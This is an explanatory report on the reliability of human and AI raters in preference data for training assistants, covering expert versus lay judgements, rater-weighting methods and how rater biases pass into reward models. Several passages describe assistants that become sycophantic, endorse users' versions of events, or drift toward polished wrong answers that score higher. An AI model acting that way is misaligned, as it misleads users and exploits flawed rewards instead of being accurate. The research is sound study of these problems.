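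Cong and colleagues compared human and AI raters using 1,600 summaries of news articles, which three experts and five crowdworkers had already scored on four attributes. They had 17 fairly small open models score the same summaries, then fitted a separate Rasch model to each panel's scores. The AI panel's estimates of quality were more reliable than the human panel's (0.95 against 0.86), meaning that random error accounted for less of the variation in its estimates. A panel of 17 people would probably have reached about 0.93, so much of this advantage came from the number of raters. The two panels' estimates had a correlation of only 0.37, so both panels could rank the summaries fairly reliably while often ranking them differently.

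The rank correlation was 0.41 when Cong and colleagues used only the seven larger AI models, and rose to 0.69 when they also left out the crowdworkers. The experts may have judged more accurately, or they may have shared a standard with the AI models. The Rasch model can't distinguish these explanations because it has no measure of quality apart from the scores.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used the same approach to look for halo effects in AI models that score essays. The models' halo effects seemed at least as strong as those of human raters who had used a different scoring scheme. When the models and humans used the same scheme, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Estimates of halo from different scoring schemes may therefore not be comparable.

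### Checked items

The Dawid-Skene method and the Rasch model both estimate a consensus. Dawid and Skene's "correct" label is the one that best explains the raters' pattern of agreement, and θ is the quality that best explains their scores. Either can be wrong when most raters make the same mistake. To detect such mistakes, a developer needs some items with answers from another source, such as a fact-check or a test that runs the code.

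A few of these items can expose a serious problem. With 50 checked pairs, the standard error for a rater who is right 80% of the time is about 6 percentage points. Ana and Ben, at about 40%, would stand out clearly from Farid.

The checked pairs must include some in which the suspected cue favours the wrong answer. If the longer answer were always correct, Ana and Ben would score about 98%. A developer can make such pairs with controlled edits, for instance by padding a wrong answer without adding new claims. OpenAI's and Anthropic's early comparisons of raters with researchers were weaker checks of this kind, because the researchers could share the raters' biases.

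### Do raters agree with themselves?

Showing a rater the same pair twice gives an estimate of random noise. If the rater makes the same choice 80% of the time and slips independently on each occasion, the slip rate s satisfies

(1 − s)² + s² = 0.80

which gives about 11%. The test can't detect a steady bias. Ana would repeat about 96% of her choices because she would usually pick the longer answer both times.

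Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. They compared the ratings that the same person gave to two very similar items, and counted the pair as inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

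The PluriHarms figure includes prompts that the researchers expected to get different ratings. For prompts they considered equivalent, about 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a reworded version at 0.

In PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases where a person had given clearly different scores to identical answers from the same model. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", meaning the person probably had no real preference to report. For example, one participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified another 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these cases, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a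 good role model.

These labels are interpretations, and some of the cases may have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants scored opening answers side by side, so a greeting might get 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside a better one. A rater who scored this way would give inconsistent scores but could still choose consistently between two answers. The 44 cases include only the inconsistent ones, so they don't show how often repeated answers get different scores.

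In PluriHarms, raters whose inconsistency was below the median rated harm an average of 13.2 points higher than the other raters did, so inconsistency was not just random noise. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The 13-point difference is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's abstract describes it as an effect of filtering too. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much.

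It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone whose ratings are mostly near the top of the scale has little room to vary. The more consistent raters may have been more careful, or just more inclined to rate everything as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it when hiring.

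### Choice blindness

In a choice-blindness experiment, the researcher secretly swaps a person's choice and checks whether they notice. Wu tried this with 50 crowdworkers, who each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. On the page after four of the comparisons, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked why it was better.

Participants explicitly noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose an answer about why people call Lucifer the "morning star", then, after the swap, praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

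This result is weaker evidence against preference data than it may seem. The swap came after participants had chosen, when they could no longer see the two answers side by side. In 34.5% of the swaps, their reasons still matched the answer they had chosen, which suggests that they remembered it and hadn't read the new page carefully. Their reasons matched the substituted answer in 21% and were too vague to match either one in 35.5%. Language models did most of this classification, and Wu had all the initial labels checked by hand.

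The experiment shows that a developer can't verify a choice by asking for a written reason, because people can write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make. It doesn't show that 91% of choices are arbitrary, since a dataset would normally record the original choice. The Michigan students who watched the Belgian lecturer were similarly unreliable at explaining their own ratings.

Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's data after randomly swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy is how often it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 with 30% swapped. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank faster, halving when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for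 the larger one. The correlation between the smaller model's scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. A standard accuracy test may therefore fail to reveal unreliable raters, even as the reward model comes to depend more on a superficial cue such as length.

### Stress as a possible shared bias

Raters can also change over a working day or a long project. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who rate under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but has no data from raters. Evidence that annotation work can be distressing comes mainly from content moderation, where people spend their days looking at violent or abusive material.

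Their calculations illustrate why a small shared shift could matter. If 20% of judgements come from stressed raters, and stress raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 3 points. For two otherwise equal answers, that moves the probability from 50% to 53% and adds about 0.12 to the comforting answer's reward.

Shared working conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If n raters work in a group and their judgements have a correlation of ρ within the group, the sample is effectively smaller by a factor of

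1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters of assistant models.

Developers could test part of the hypothesis by repeating a few comparisons at the start and end of a shift. If raters chose the comforting answer more often the second time, a change in the raters would explain this better than a change in the prompts. Testing whether exposure to distressing material causes the drift would require work histories that only the companies hold.

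### Learning how much to trust each rater

Some training methods estimate reliability while they train the assistant model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapted the idea behind Dawid and Skene's method to preference data. Their method usually starts by assuming that each rater is right 90% of the time. For each comparison, it then calculates the probability w that the rater's recorded choice is correct:

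w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

where η is the rater's estimated reliability, and p is the probability that the chosen answer is better according to the model in training.

If the model puts this probability at only 20%, w is still 0.69 for a rater with a reliability of 0.9, but it is 0.27 for a rater with a reliability of 0.6. Training treats w as the chance that the label is right, so a w of 0.27 pushes the model towards the answer the rater rejected. This means RE-PO can reverse a label as well as give it less weight. RE-PO then moves the rater's reliability towards the average w of that rater's labels, and repeats the process as training continues.

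Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 raters, some of them domain experts. The method estimated a reliability close to 1 for most raters and substantially lower values for a smaller group. This pattern held with two language models and several starting values for reliability. The resulting assistant models did better on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers. Adjusted for length, Llama 3's win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains were similar with a different AI judge.

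These results show that AI judges preferred the new models' answers. They don't show that the raters with low estimated reliability were wrong. The estimate of a rater's reliability depends on p, which comes from a model that already favors some answers and is being trained on the same raters' labels. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they warn that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat incorrect labels as reliable. In their controlled test, the estimates closely followed the true figures. But the researchers had added artificial noise to the labels and treated GPT-4o's choices as the truth, so they didn't test what happens when most raters share a bias.

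The method seems to catch some real errors. In a dataset without rater identities, one prompt asked for a single number that would classify a text about a film. The "chosen" answer gave the right number, then rambled through a series of other texts, misclassifying some. The rejected answer gave the right number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 4% that the preference label was correct.

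### Does down-weighting remove errors or minority judgements?

Methods that estimate reliability from consensus can penalize both experts and people with different values, because they treat disagreement as a sign of error. If eight lay raters and two pharmacists compare answers about medicines, and the lay raters keep choosing clearly written answers with dangerous doses, the pharmacists would be outvoted each time and get low reliability scores. On other questions, the minority may have different values. If 30% of raters find a joke offensive and 70% don't, giving the 30% less weight doesn't correct a mistake.

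Checking whether the dissenters agree with one another can help. Two raters who each side with the majority 40% of the time would agree with each other on about 52% of pairs if their judgements were otherwise unrelated. If they agree on 90%, they probably share some knowledge, value or bias. Repeat ratings of the same pair also help, since someone who makes the same unusual choice each time is unlikely to be guessing.

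Other statistical methods keep such groups apart. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts people who rate texts for racism into clusters with similar perspectives, and gives each cluster its own severity scale instead of producing a single consensus label. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices fits an average rater who may not resemble any real one. It therefore calibrates scores separately for each rater, and pulls the adjustments towards a common value to reduce the effect of noise.

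A developer who keeps the minority's judgements separate must still decide which of them the assistant should learn from. In the pharmacists' case, the developer can check the safe dose in a reference book and then give the pharmacists more weight instead of less. For the joke, the developer has to decide whose reactions the assistant should take into account.

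## Do experts judge answers differently from lay raters?

Experts and lay raters often choose different answers, particularly when one answer contains mistakes or when the choice is partly a matter of taste. They agree more about warmth and clarity, and both groups sometimes prefer a chatbot's answer to a professional's. Experts also disagree with one another, sometimes so much that one expert's judgement is a poor standard for judging anyone else's. Researchers define "expert" loosely, so their results depend a good deal on whom they recruited.

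### Deliberately flawed answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked people to compare answers with known faults. They chose 40 questions that needed no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one version was correct, three contained factual errors, and two contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended faults.

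Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major ones were false facts and bad suggestions. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

On Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers judged all 5,280 pairs, an average of 14 each. The 20 experts judged 200 of these pairs, ten each, with the same instructions. They counted as experts because they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They did not specialize in the questions' subjects, so they were closer to well-educated lay raters than to domain experts.

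Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. The formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings and a tie counts as half a win. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers, 100 words | Crowdworkers, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
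| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Crowdworkers preferred long answers with several major errors to short correct ones, giving Elo ratings of 1025 and 970. Experts preferred the short correct answers, which had a rating of 1029 against 892 for the long ones. These gaps imply that crowdworkers would choose the wrong answer 58% of the time, while experts would choose the correct one 69% of the time. A reward model that fitted these rates would score the wrong answer 0.32 higher if trained on the crowdworkers' choices, and the correct answer 0.79 higher if trained on the experts' choices.

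The ratings also allow a rough estimate of how often each group noticed the major errors. When both answers were correct, crowdworkers preferred the longer one 67% of the time and experts 68%. Suppose that raters who notice the errors always choose the correct answer, and that raters who don't notice them choose by length as before. If crowdworkers notice the errors in a share d of cases, they choose the short correct answer with probability

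d + (1 − d) × 0.33

The crowdworkers' actual rate of 42% gives a d of about 0.13, and the same calculation gives 0.54 for the experts. If both answers are long, so that raters who miss the errors have to guess, the estimates are 0.19 and 0.65. The experts therefore seem to have acted on major errors three or four times as often as the crowdworkers, but still missed many.

The experts' figures are imprecise. The experts judged each of the 66 possible pairings of the 12 kinds of answer only about three times. The 69% is inferred from how both kinds of answer did against all the others, and the Elo gap used to calculate it has a standard error of roughly 60 to 70 points.

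The two groups' choices agreed little more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.08). This doesn't show that the groups had entirely different standards, because each pair had only about one judgement from each group, and random noise in either judgement lowers kappa. No two experts judged the same pair, so the study can't show whether experts agreed more with one another.

The experts probably read more carefully than the crowdworkers, since doubting Floga doesn't require a master's degree. They spent about two minutes on each pair, while crowdworkers could submit a choice after 20 seconds. The results for minor errors are consistent with this explanation. Neither group could easily recognise a single invented name without looking it up, and adding one to a long answer lowered its rating by only 17 points among crowdworkers and 25 among experts.

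### Rating accuracy separately

Hosking and colleagues' regression did not show whether raters ignore factual errors or fail to notice them. Wu and Aji's next test suggests that crowdworkers mostly fail to notice them. Raters compared the same kinds of answer separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language, so that a preference for more detail need not affect their judgement of accuracy.

Crowdworkers still rated short answers with several major errors almost as accurate as short correct answers (955 versus 963). That difference predicts a win rate of 51% for the correct answer, which is close to chance. If the crowdworkers had noticed the errors but cared more about something else, the accuracy ratings should have been further apart.

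Experts were much better than lay raters at ranking answers by accuracy, and their accuracy ratings were close to their earlier overall ratings. Wu and Aji conclude that experts prioritize facts, but an expert's general opinion of an answer may also have influenced the accuracy rating.

### Dietitians, psychologists and an AI judge

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten registered dietitians compare pairs of answers to 25 prompts about nutrition, and ten clinical psychologists do the same for 25 prompts about mental health. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4o and the other from the older GPT-3.5. Ten lay users for each field later judged the same pairs.

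The researchers then measured how often each group agreed with an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. They used GPT-4, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as a dietitian or psychologist.

| Agreement | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with the ordinary judge | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users with the ordinary judge | 80% | 80% |
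| Experts with the judge acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users with the judge acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Lay users agreed with the judge more often than experts did under both sets of instructions. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models like the judge mostly on lay preferences. They didn't test this, and the judge may also have favoured answers from GPT-4o because the two models are closely related.

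The gap is less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.0001) suggests. Agreement rates of 64% and 80% correspond to 16 and 20 of the 25 prompts. Treating ten people's answers to those prompts as 250 independent judgements would give a p-value about that small. But people who judge the same pair respond to the same features, so the data contain less information than 250 independent judgements would.

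These figures also don't show which group was more accurate, because they only measure agreement with an AI judge. If the judge is right about 64% of the pairs, a rater who is always right will agree with it 64% of the time, while a rater who makes exactly the same mistakes will agree with it 100% of the time. For example, lay users and the judge may both have preferred more detailed answers. The researchers had no answer key to check the ratings against.

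According to *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), AI judges gave different scores to the same responses to medical cases, even with the same scoring criteria. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians and Gemini both gave an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59%. Whether a rater seems to agree with an AI judge could therefore depend on which model the researchers chose.

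The experts' written reasons are better evidence that their knowledge mattered. A dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and a psychologist objected to one that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. The judge often missed such problems. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas a psychologist praised one answer for being short because a reader with possible obsessive-compulsive disorder might worry more after reading too much.

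### Accuracy in medical answers

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* compares physicians and patients more directly, by having both groups rate answers about inflammatory bowel disease from doctors and from ChatGPT. Physicians considered the doctors' answers more accurate, while patients considered ChatGPT's slightly more accurate. Neither group's ratings of overall quality differed significantly between the two sources, and both groups thought ChatGPT's answers were more complete. A dataset with only overall scores would not have shown the disagreement about accuracy.

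The patients may have taken completeness as a sign of accuracy, or the physicians may have favoured answers that sounded like their own. Only an independent check of the facts could settle this. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, which makes it more plausible that the patients had missed mistakes.

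But people with different levels of experience can also prefer the same answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators classed as beginner, advanced and expert compared physicians' advice about medicines with a chatbot's. They preferred the physicians' answer in 98.6%, 97.1% and 100% of 70 cases. They agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors:

| Evaluator | Physicians' answers with an error | Chatbot's answers with an error |
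|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Advanced | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The raters agreed much more about which answers they preferred (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943) than about errors (0.486). On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The expert may have recognised mistakes that the others missed, or may have been stricter about what counts as a mistake. Either way, preference data from the beginner and the expert would have looked almost identical, because the physicians' answers were so clearly better overall. Choosing between two AI answers of similar quality is harder, and a single error that a rater misses can determine which is better.

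### Answers that agree with the user

Lay raters can also miss what an answer does, even with a list of things to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's answers to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. They distinguished soothing, which comforts the user; reframing, which offers another view of the situation; and endorsement, which mainly means agreeing with the user about what caused a problem or who was in the wrong.

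The model answered each post once without a persona, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Across 8,930 answers, both personas made the model more soothing. The friend persona also increased endorsement and reduced reframing, while the therapist persona reduced endorsement and increased reframing.

In a smaller set of 90 answers, 94 US adults looked for nine behaviours, three of them forms of endorsement. Two clinically trained raters independently coded 60 of the same answers. In the 30 cases where both trained raters found a form of endorsement, a majority of lay raters also found it in 18 (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). The lay raters detected 86% of the soothing behaviours and 67% of the reframing ones.

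The lay raters gave the friend's answers 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference too small to matter much. A developer who collected only these ratings would have little reason to discourage endorsement.

The clinically trained raters coded behaviours and didn't rate helpfulness, so this result doesn't show that they would have preferred the therapist's answers. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, since a user may be right about having been treated unfairly. The experts themselves were not very consistent in coding endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 compared with 0.80 for soothing. Using only the cases on which both agreed made the standard more reliable, but it leaves unknown how many of those cases a third expert would have found.

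### When both groups prefer the AI's answer

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) found that experts and lay raters had similar preferences. The researchers took 90 mental health questions from a public forum where licensed therapists post answers, and collected new answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. They then asked 150 users and 23 licensed therapists to rate the original and new answers, without telling them that some came from AI models.

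Users and therapists both rated the AI answers higher for clarity, support, respect, answering the question and overall liking, and therapists also rated them as more professionally acceptable. However, each therapist rated only one answer from each model, and only three of the 18 comparisons of therapists' ratings met the researchers' stricter threshold for statistical significance. All 18 favored the AI answers, so therapists probably did prefer them, but by how much is uncertain.

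The comparison may have favoured the AI models. Therapists had written their answers for a public message board, so these may not have been their best work, and the AI answers were longer. The researchers screened all the answers for harmful content but did not count factual errors. Despite their ratings, only about a quarter of the therapists who rated the answers would recommend an AI model for general information about mental health, and only 4% would recommend one for the sort of advice people get in a therapy session.

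Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *When AI Gives Advice*, using a broader definition of an expert. They recruited teachers, human-resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors, and acknowledged that these people "may not technically be" experts. These raters ranked advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular Reddit replies to people struggling with self-discipline. The AI models' lead grew when the question was about long-term benefit, so the raters weren't responding only to what would please the recipient immediately. They also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

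The pattern extends to empathy in medicine. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, reports that patients, clinicians and third parties all tended to rate AI answers as at least as empathic as physicians' answers. The average difference was large, about one standard deviation in the AI's favour. Ruben and colleagues found that chatbot replies contained more validation, more praise for seeking help and more medical information than physicians' replies, and seemed less hurried. These differences help explain such ratings, and raters need no medical training to notice them.

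Lay raters don't always prefer the AI's answer, though. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, patients judged chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. For questions about medical decisions, they gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to about 49% of the chatbot's replies and 7% of the physicians'. For general patient education, trust did not differ significantly. The patients could therefore tell the two sources apart on at least one type of difficult question, perhaps because the chatbot's replies about decisions were visibly incomplete.

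Studies that compare AI answers with human ones can only partly predict how experts would label preference data, because both answers in preference data usually come from AI models. If both are warm and well organised, raters can't use those qualities to choose between them, so any difference in how well raters notice errors matters more.

### Creative writing

Trained writers and general readers can disagree strongly about literary quality, which can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their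 own excerpts.

In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received instructions and sample passages. In the other, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

| AI model | Question | Trained writers choosing the AI | General readers choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and samples | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
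| Instructions and samples | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Further training | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Further training | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

The win rates in the first two rows are converted from the paper's odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so its square root gives the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. For the trained writers' judgements of quality, the ratio of 0.13 gives odds of 0.36 and a win rate of 0.36 / 1.36, or 27%. The same conversion reproduces the win rates that the paper gives for the models with further training.

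Without further training, the models wrote excerpts that most trained writers rejected but a small majority of general readers preferred. The trained writers were less likely to choose an excerpt that detection software identified as AI-written, and clichés explained about 16% of this effect. General readers were much less sensitive to the features the software detected.

Someone who has read a lot of fiction may notice clichés that others miss, but a general reader may also notice the same phrase and like it. The experiment doesn't separate differences in knowledge from differences in taste, and it doesn't show that the general readers were wrong. The trained writers may also have favoured conventions that they and the people who wrote the human excerpts had learned in similar programmes.

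Trained writers also agreed with one another more than general readers did about the quality of excerpts from models without further training (kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08). General readers had no strong common standard, and their 57% was a slight overall tendency among people with varied tastes. For excerpts from models with further training, kappa among the trained writers rose to 0.67, even though their average preference was closer to an even split. They mostly agreed on which excerpts were better, and the better ones came from both sources.

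### How far do experts disagree?

The professionals in Szymanski and colleagues' study agreed with one another 73% of the time overall. If each pair had one correct choice and the experts made independent mistakes, each expert's accuracy a would satisfy

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

which gives about 84%. But some pairs may not have had a correct choice, since two good dietitians can reasonably differ over whether a client needs more detail.

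Some disagreements between experts are consistent enough to reflect different principles. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers on eight criteria. Their ratings differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could be most serious, and least about ADHD. The researchers attribute the disagreement to differences in tolerance for clinical risk and in views on how directive a model should be.

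If the psychiatrists differed only in strictness, they would still choose the same answer when comparing two, but a disagreement about how directive to be would affect their choices. One psychiatrist would choose the answer that tells a suicidal user exactly what to do, and another might choose the more exploratory one. Averaging their choices would produce a compromise that neither had recommended.

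Experts disagree even when they have documents to check. In *VeriFact* (2025), 25 clinicians checked statements about patients against the patients' health records, with three clinicians labelling each statement. They agreed on 88.5% of the single claims from AI-written summaries, but on only 66.6% of whole sentences from human-written ones. A whole sentence is harder to label because some of its claims may be true and others not. Agreement was also much lower, between 30.8% and 50.7%, on statements that the records did not support than on those they did. The unsupported statements are the most likely to be errors, which developers most need clinicians to identify.

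Difficulty affects experts in other fields as well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examines people and AI models that sort texts into categories. Agreement between subject experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that the AI models disagreed about. Agreement on easy items may therefore indicate little about agreement on the difficult ones that developers hire experts to judge.

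Three communication specialists rated conversations for *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) and mostly agreed. The researchers considered the remaining disagreements reasonable, warned against treating expert labels as the truth, and used the median of the three ratings only as a reference.

### Do experts show halo effects?

Knowing a subject doesn't necessarily prevent a halo effect. Thorndike found one among army superiors who knew the work they were judging. Some of Wu and Aji's results are consistent with a halo effect among experts, though the studies of AI answers discussed here were not designed to measure one.

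When the experts judged accuracy alone, long correct answers received a rating of 1180 and short correct ones 1040. This gap implies that the experts would call the longer answer more accurate 69% of the time, even though neither contained a factual error. Length seems to have influenced their judgements of accuracy. But some raters may have reasoned that a longer answer contains more true statements, which would be a misreading of the question rather than a halo effect.

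Factual errors also seem to have lowered the experts' ratings of language. Long answers with major factual errors got a language rating of 1010, almost as low as the 992 for long answers with grammatical mistakes, while long correct answers got 1109. This resembles Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters saw extra faults in an answer they already considered bad. But the instructions defined language broadly enough to include clarity and coherence, and an answer that recommends Floga may really be less coherent than one that recommends yoga.

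Length did not influence the experts less overall, either. Across the six pairs of long and short versions, the long one led by an average of 93 Elo points among crowdworkers and 154 among experts. Wu and Aji still describe the experts as the least biased towards length, based on how often each group chose the longer answer. Random choices and frequent ties push ratings towards the starting value of 1000, so the crowdworkers' smaller Elo gap may reflect noise as much as indifference to length. The experts also tended to favour whichever answer appeared second.

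These experts were qualified only by their education. A dietitian has less need to judge a claim about carbohydrates by the answer's length, but may rely on such cues as much as anyone else when a claim takes an hour to verify. People with professional knowledge may also lack the confidence to use it, like the clinicians who deferred to an AI system's mistaken explanations.

### Knowledge, effort or values?

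Experts and lay raters may disagree because they differ in knowledge, effort or values. If knowledge is the cause, the disagreement should shrink when lay raters learn which claims are false. If effort is the cause, it should shrink when both groups spend the same time on the task and receive the same pay. Disagreement caused by different values should remain after both changes. Few studies can separate these causes cleanly, because researchers usually pay experts more and often ask more of them.

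Szymanski and colleagues gave each professional a $75 gift card and paid lay users $12 an hour. They asked the professionals to explain every choice in writing and answer two further questions about each pair, but asked lay users only which answer was better overall. Having to discuss accuracy or professional standards may have made the professionals focus more on them, as Hosking and colleagues think a list of errors did with their raters. The professionals' comments show knowledge of their fields, but some of the gap in agreement may have come from the extra questions and written explanations.

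Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $75 to $100 for ten comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour, so the trained writers may have read more closely. But general readers consistently leaned towards the AI's prose, and careless reading alone would more likely have produced an even split, so the two groups probably differed in taste too.

The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study had trouble recognising when sympathy had turned into agreement with the user's version of events. Lack of training is a more likely explanation than lack of interest. The raters were evidently reading the answers, because they detected soothing as often as one would hope and correctly guessed which persona had written an answer 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

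The therapists who preferred AI answers had the weakest financial incentive of any expert group discussed here. Wang and colleagues entered them in a lottery for a single $100 gift card, while ordinary users each earned $10. Better pay might have made the therapists read more critically, or it might not have changed their ratings, since most of the questions were about qualities such as clarity and respect, which a reader can judge without checking facts.

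## What do reward models learn from lay and from expert ratings?

Researchers have traced preferences for length, lists and bold text from preference data into reward models, and then into assistant models. It is much less clear whether expert ratings would prevent this. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of reward models trained separately on lay and expert ratings of the same answers.

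### How a bias becomes part of the reward

Suppose raters compare a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the content of the correct answer is worth 1.0 to them and the content of the wrong answer 0.4. If they judged only content, they would choose the wrong answer

1 / (1 + exp(0.6)) = 35%

of the time. But they also like the polish, which is worth another 0.9 and brings the wrong answer's total to 1.3. They now choose it

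1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) = 57%

of the time, and a reward model that fits these choices scores the wrong answer 0.3 higher than the correct one.

The reward model may also add the 0.9 for polish to answers about subjects that no rater ever judged.

Labels from people who ignore polish would reduce the problem. If they supplied half the labels, the wrong answer would win 46% of comparisons, and the correct one would score about 0.14 higher. The two answers would score the same if these people supplied about 34% of the labels. Real experts would probably help less, since the experts in Wu and Aji's study also favoured long answers.

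Training an assistant model against the score can make the effect much larger. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the highest possible total goes to a model that writes each answer with a probability proportional to

p_old × exp(score / β)

If the original model wrote the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the polished wrong answer becomes about 20 times as likely as the plain correct one (exp(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 20). The model then writes it in 95% of these cases, although raters preferred it only 57% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ratio would be more than three million. Developers usually stop training well before this limit, but the model still moves in the same direction.

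A polished correct answer would score 1.9 and beat both others, so the style bonus does little harm to accuracy when the model can easily write one. It does more harm when the model can't answer correctly, because polish is then the only way to raise the score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Lists to Emojis* that a model can usually change its formatting more easily than improve its content. Hosking and colleagues found early evidence of a similar effect, in which preference training made answers disproportionately more assertive.

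### Five features and their source in the training data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models for five biases:

- length, or extra words that add little information;
- structure, such as lists;
- jargon;
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user;
- vagueness, or many broad statements instead of a few specific ones.

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than using the original answer, to reduce distortion from accidental effects of rewriting.

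Three people then chose between the versions in each pair. Crowdworkers did this for all the questions except those about vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because these questions concerned research on language processing and required specialist knowledge.

The four reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of raters preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, and the majority of raters preferred it in 20.9%. Both models and raters strongly favoured structured answers, which the models scored higher in 89.5% of pairs. The paper defines the miscalibration rate as the share of pairs on which a reward model disagrees with the majority of raters. This rate averaged 39.4% and was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

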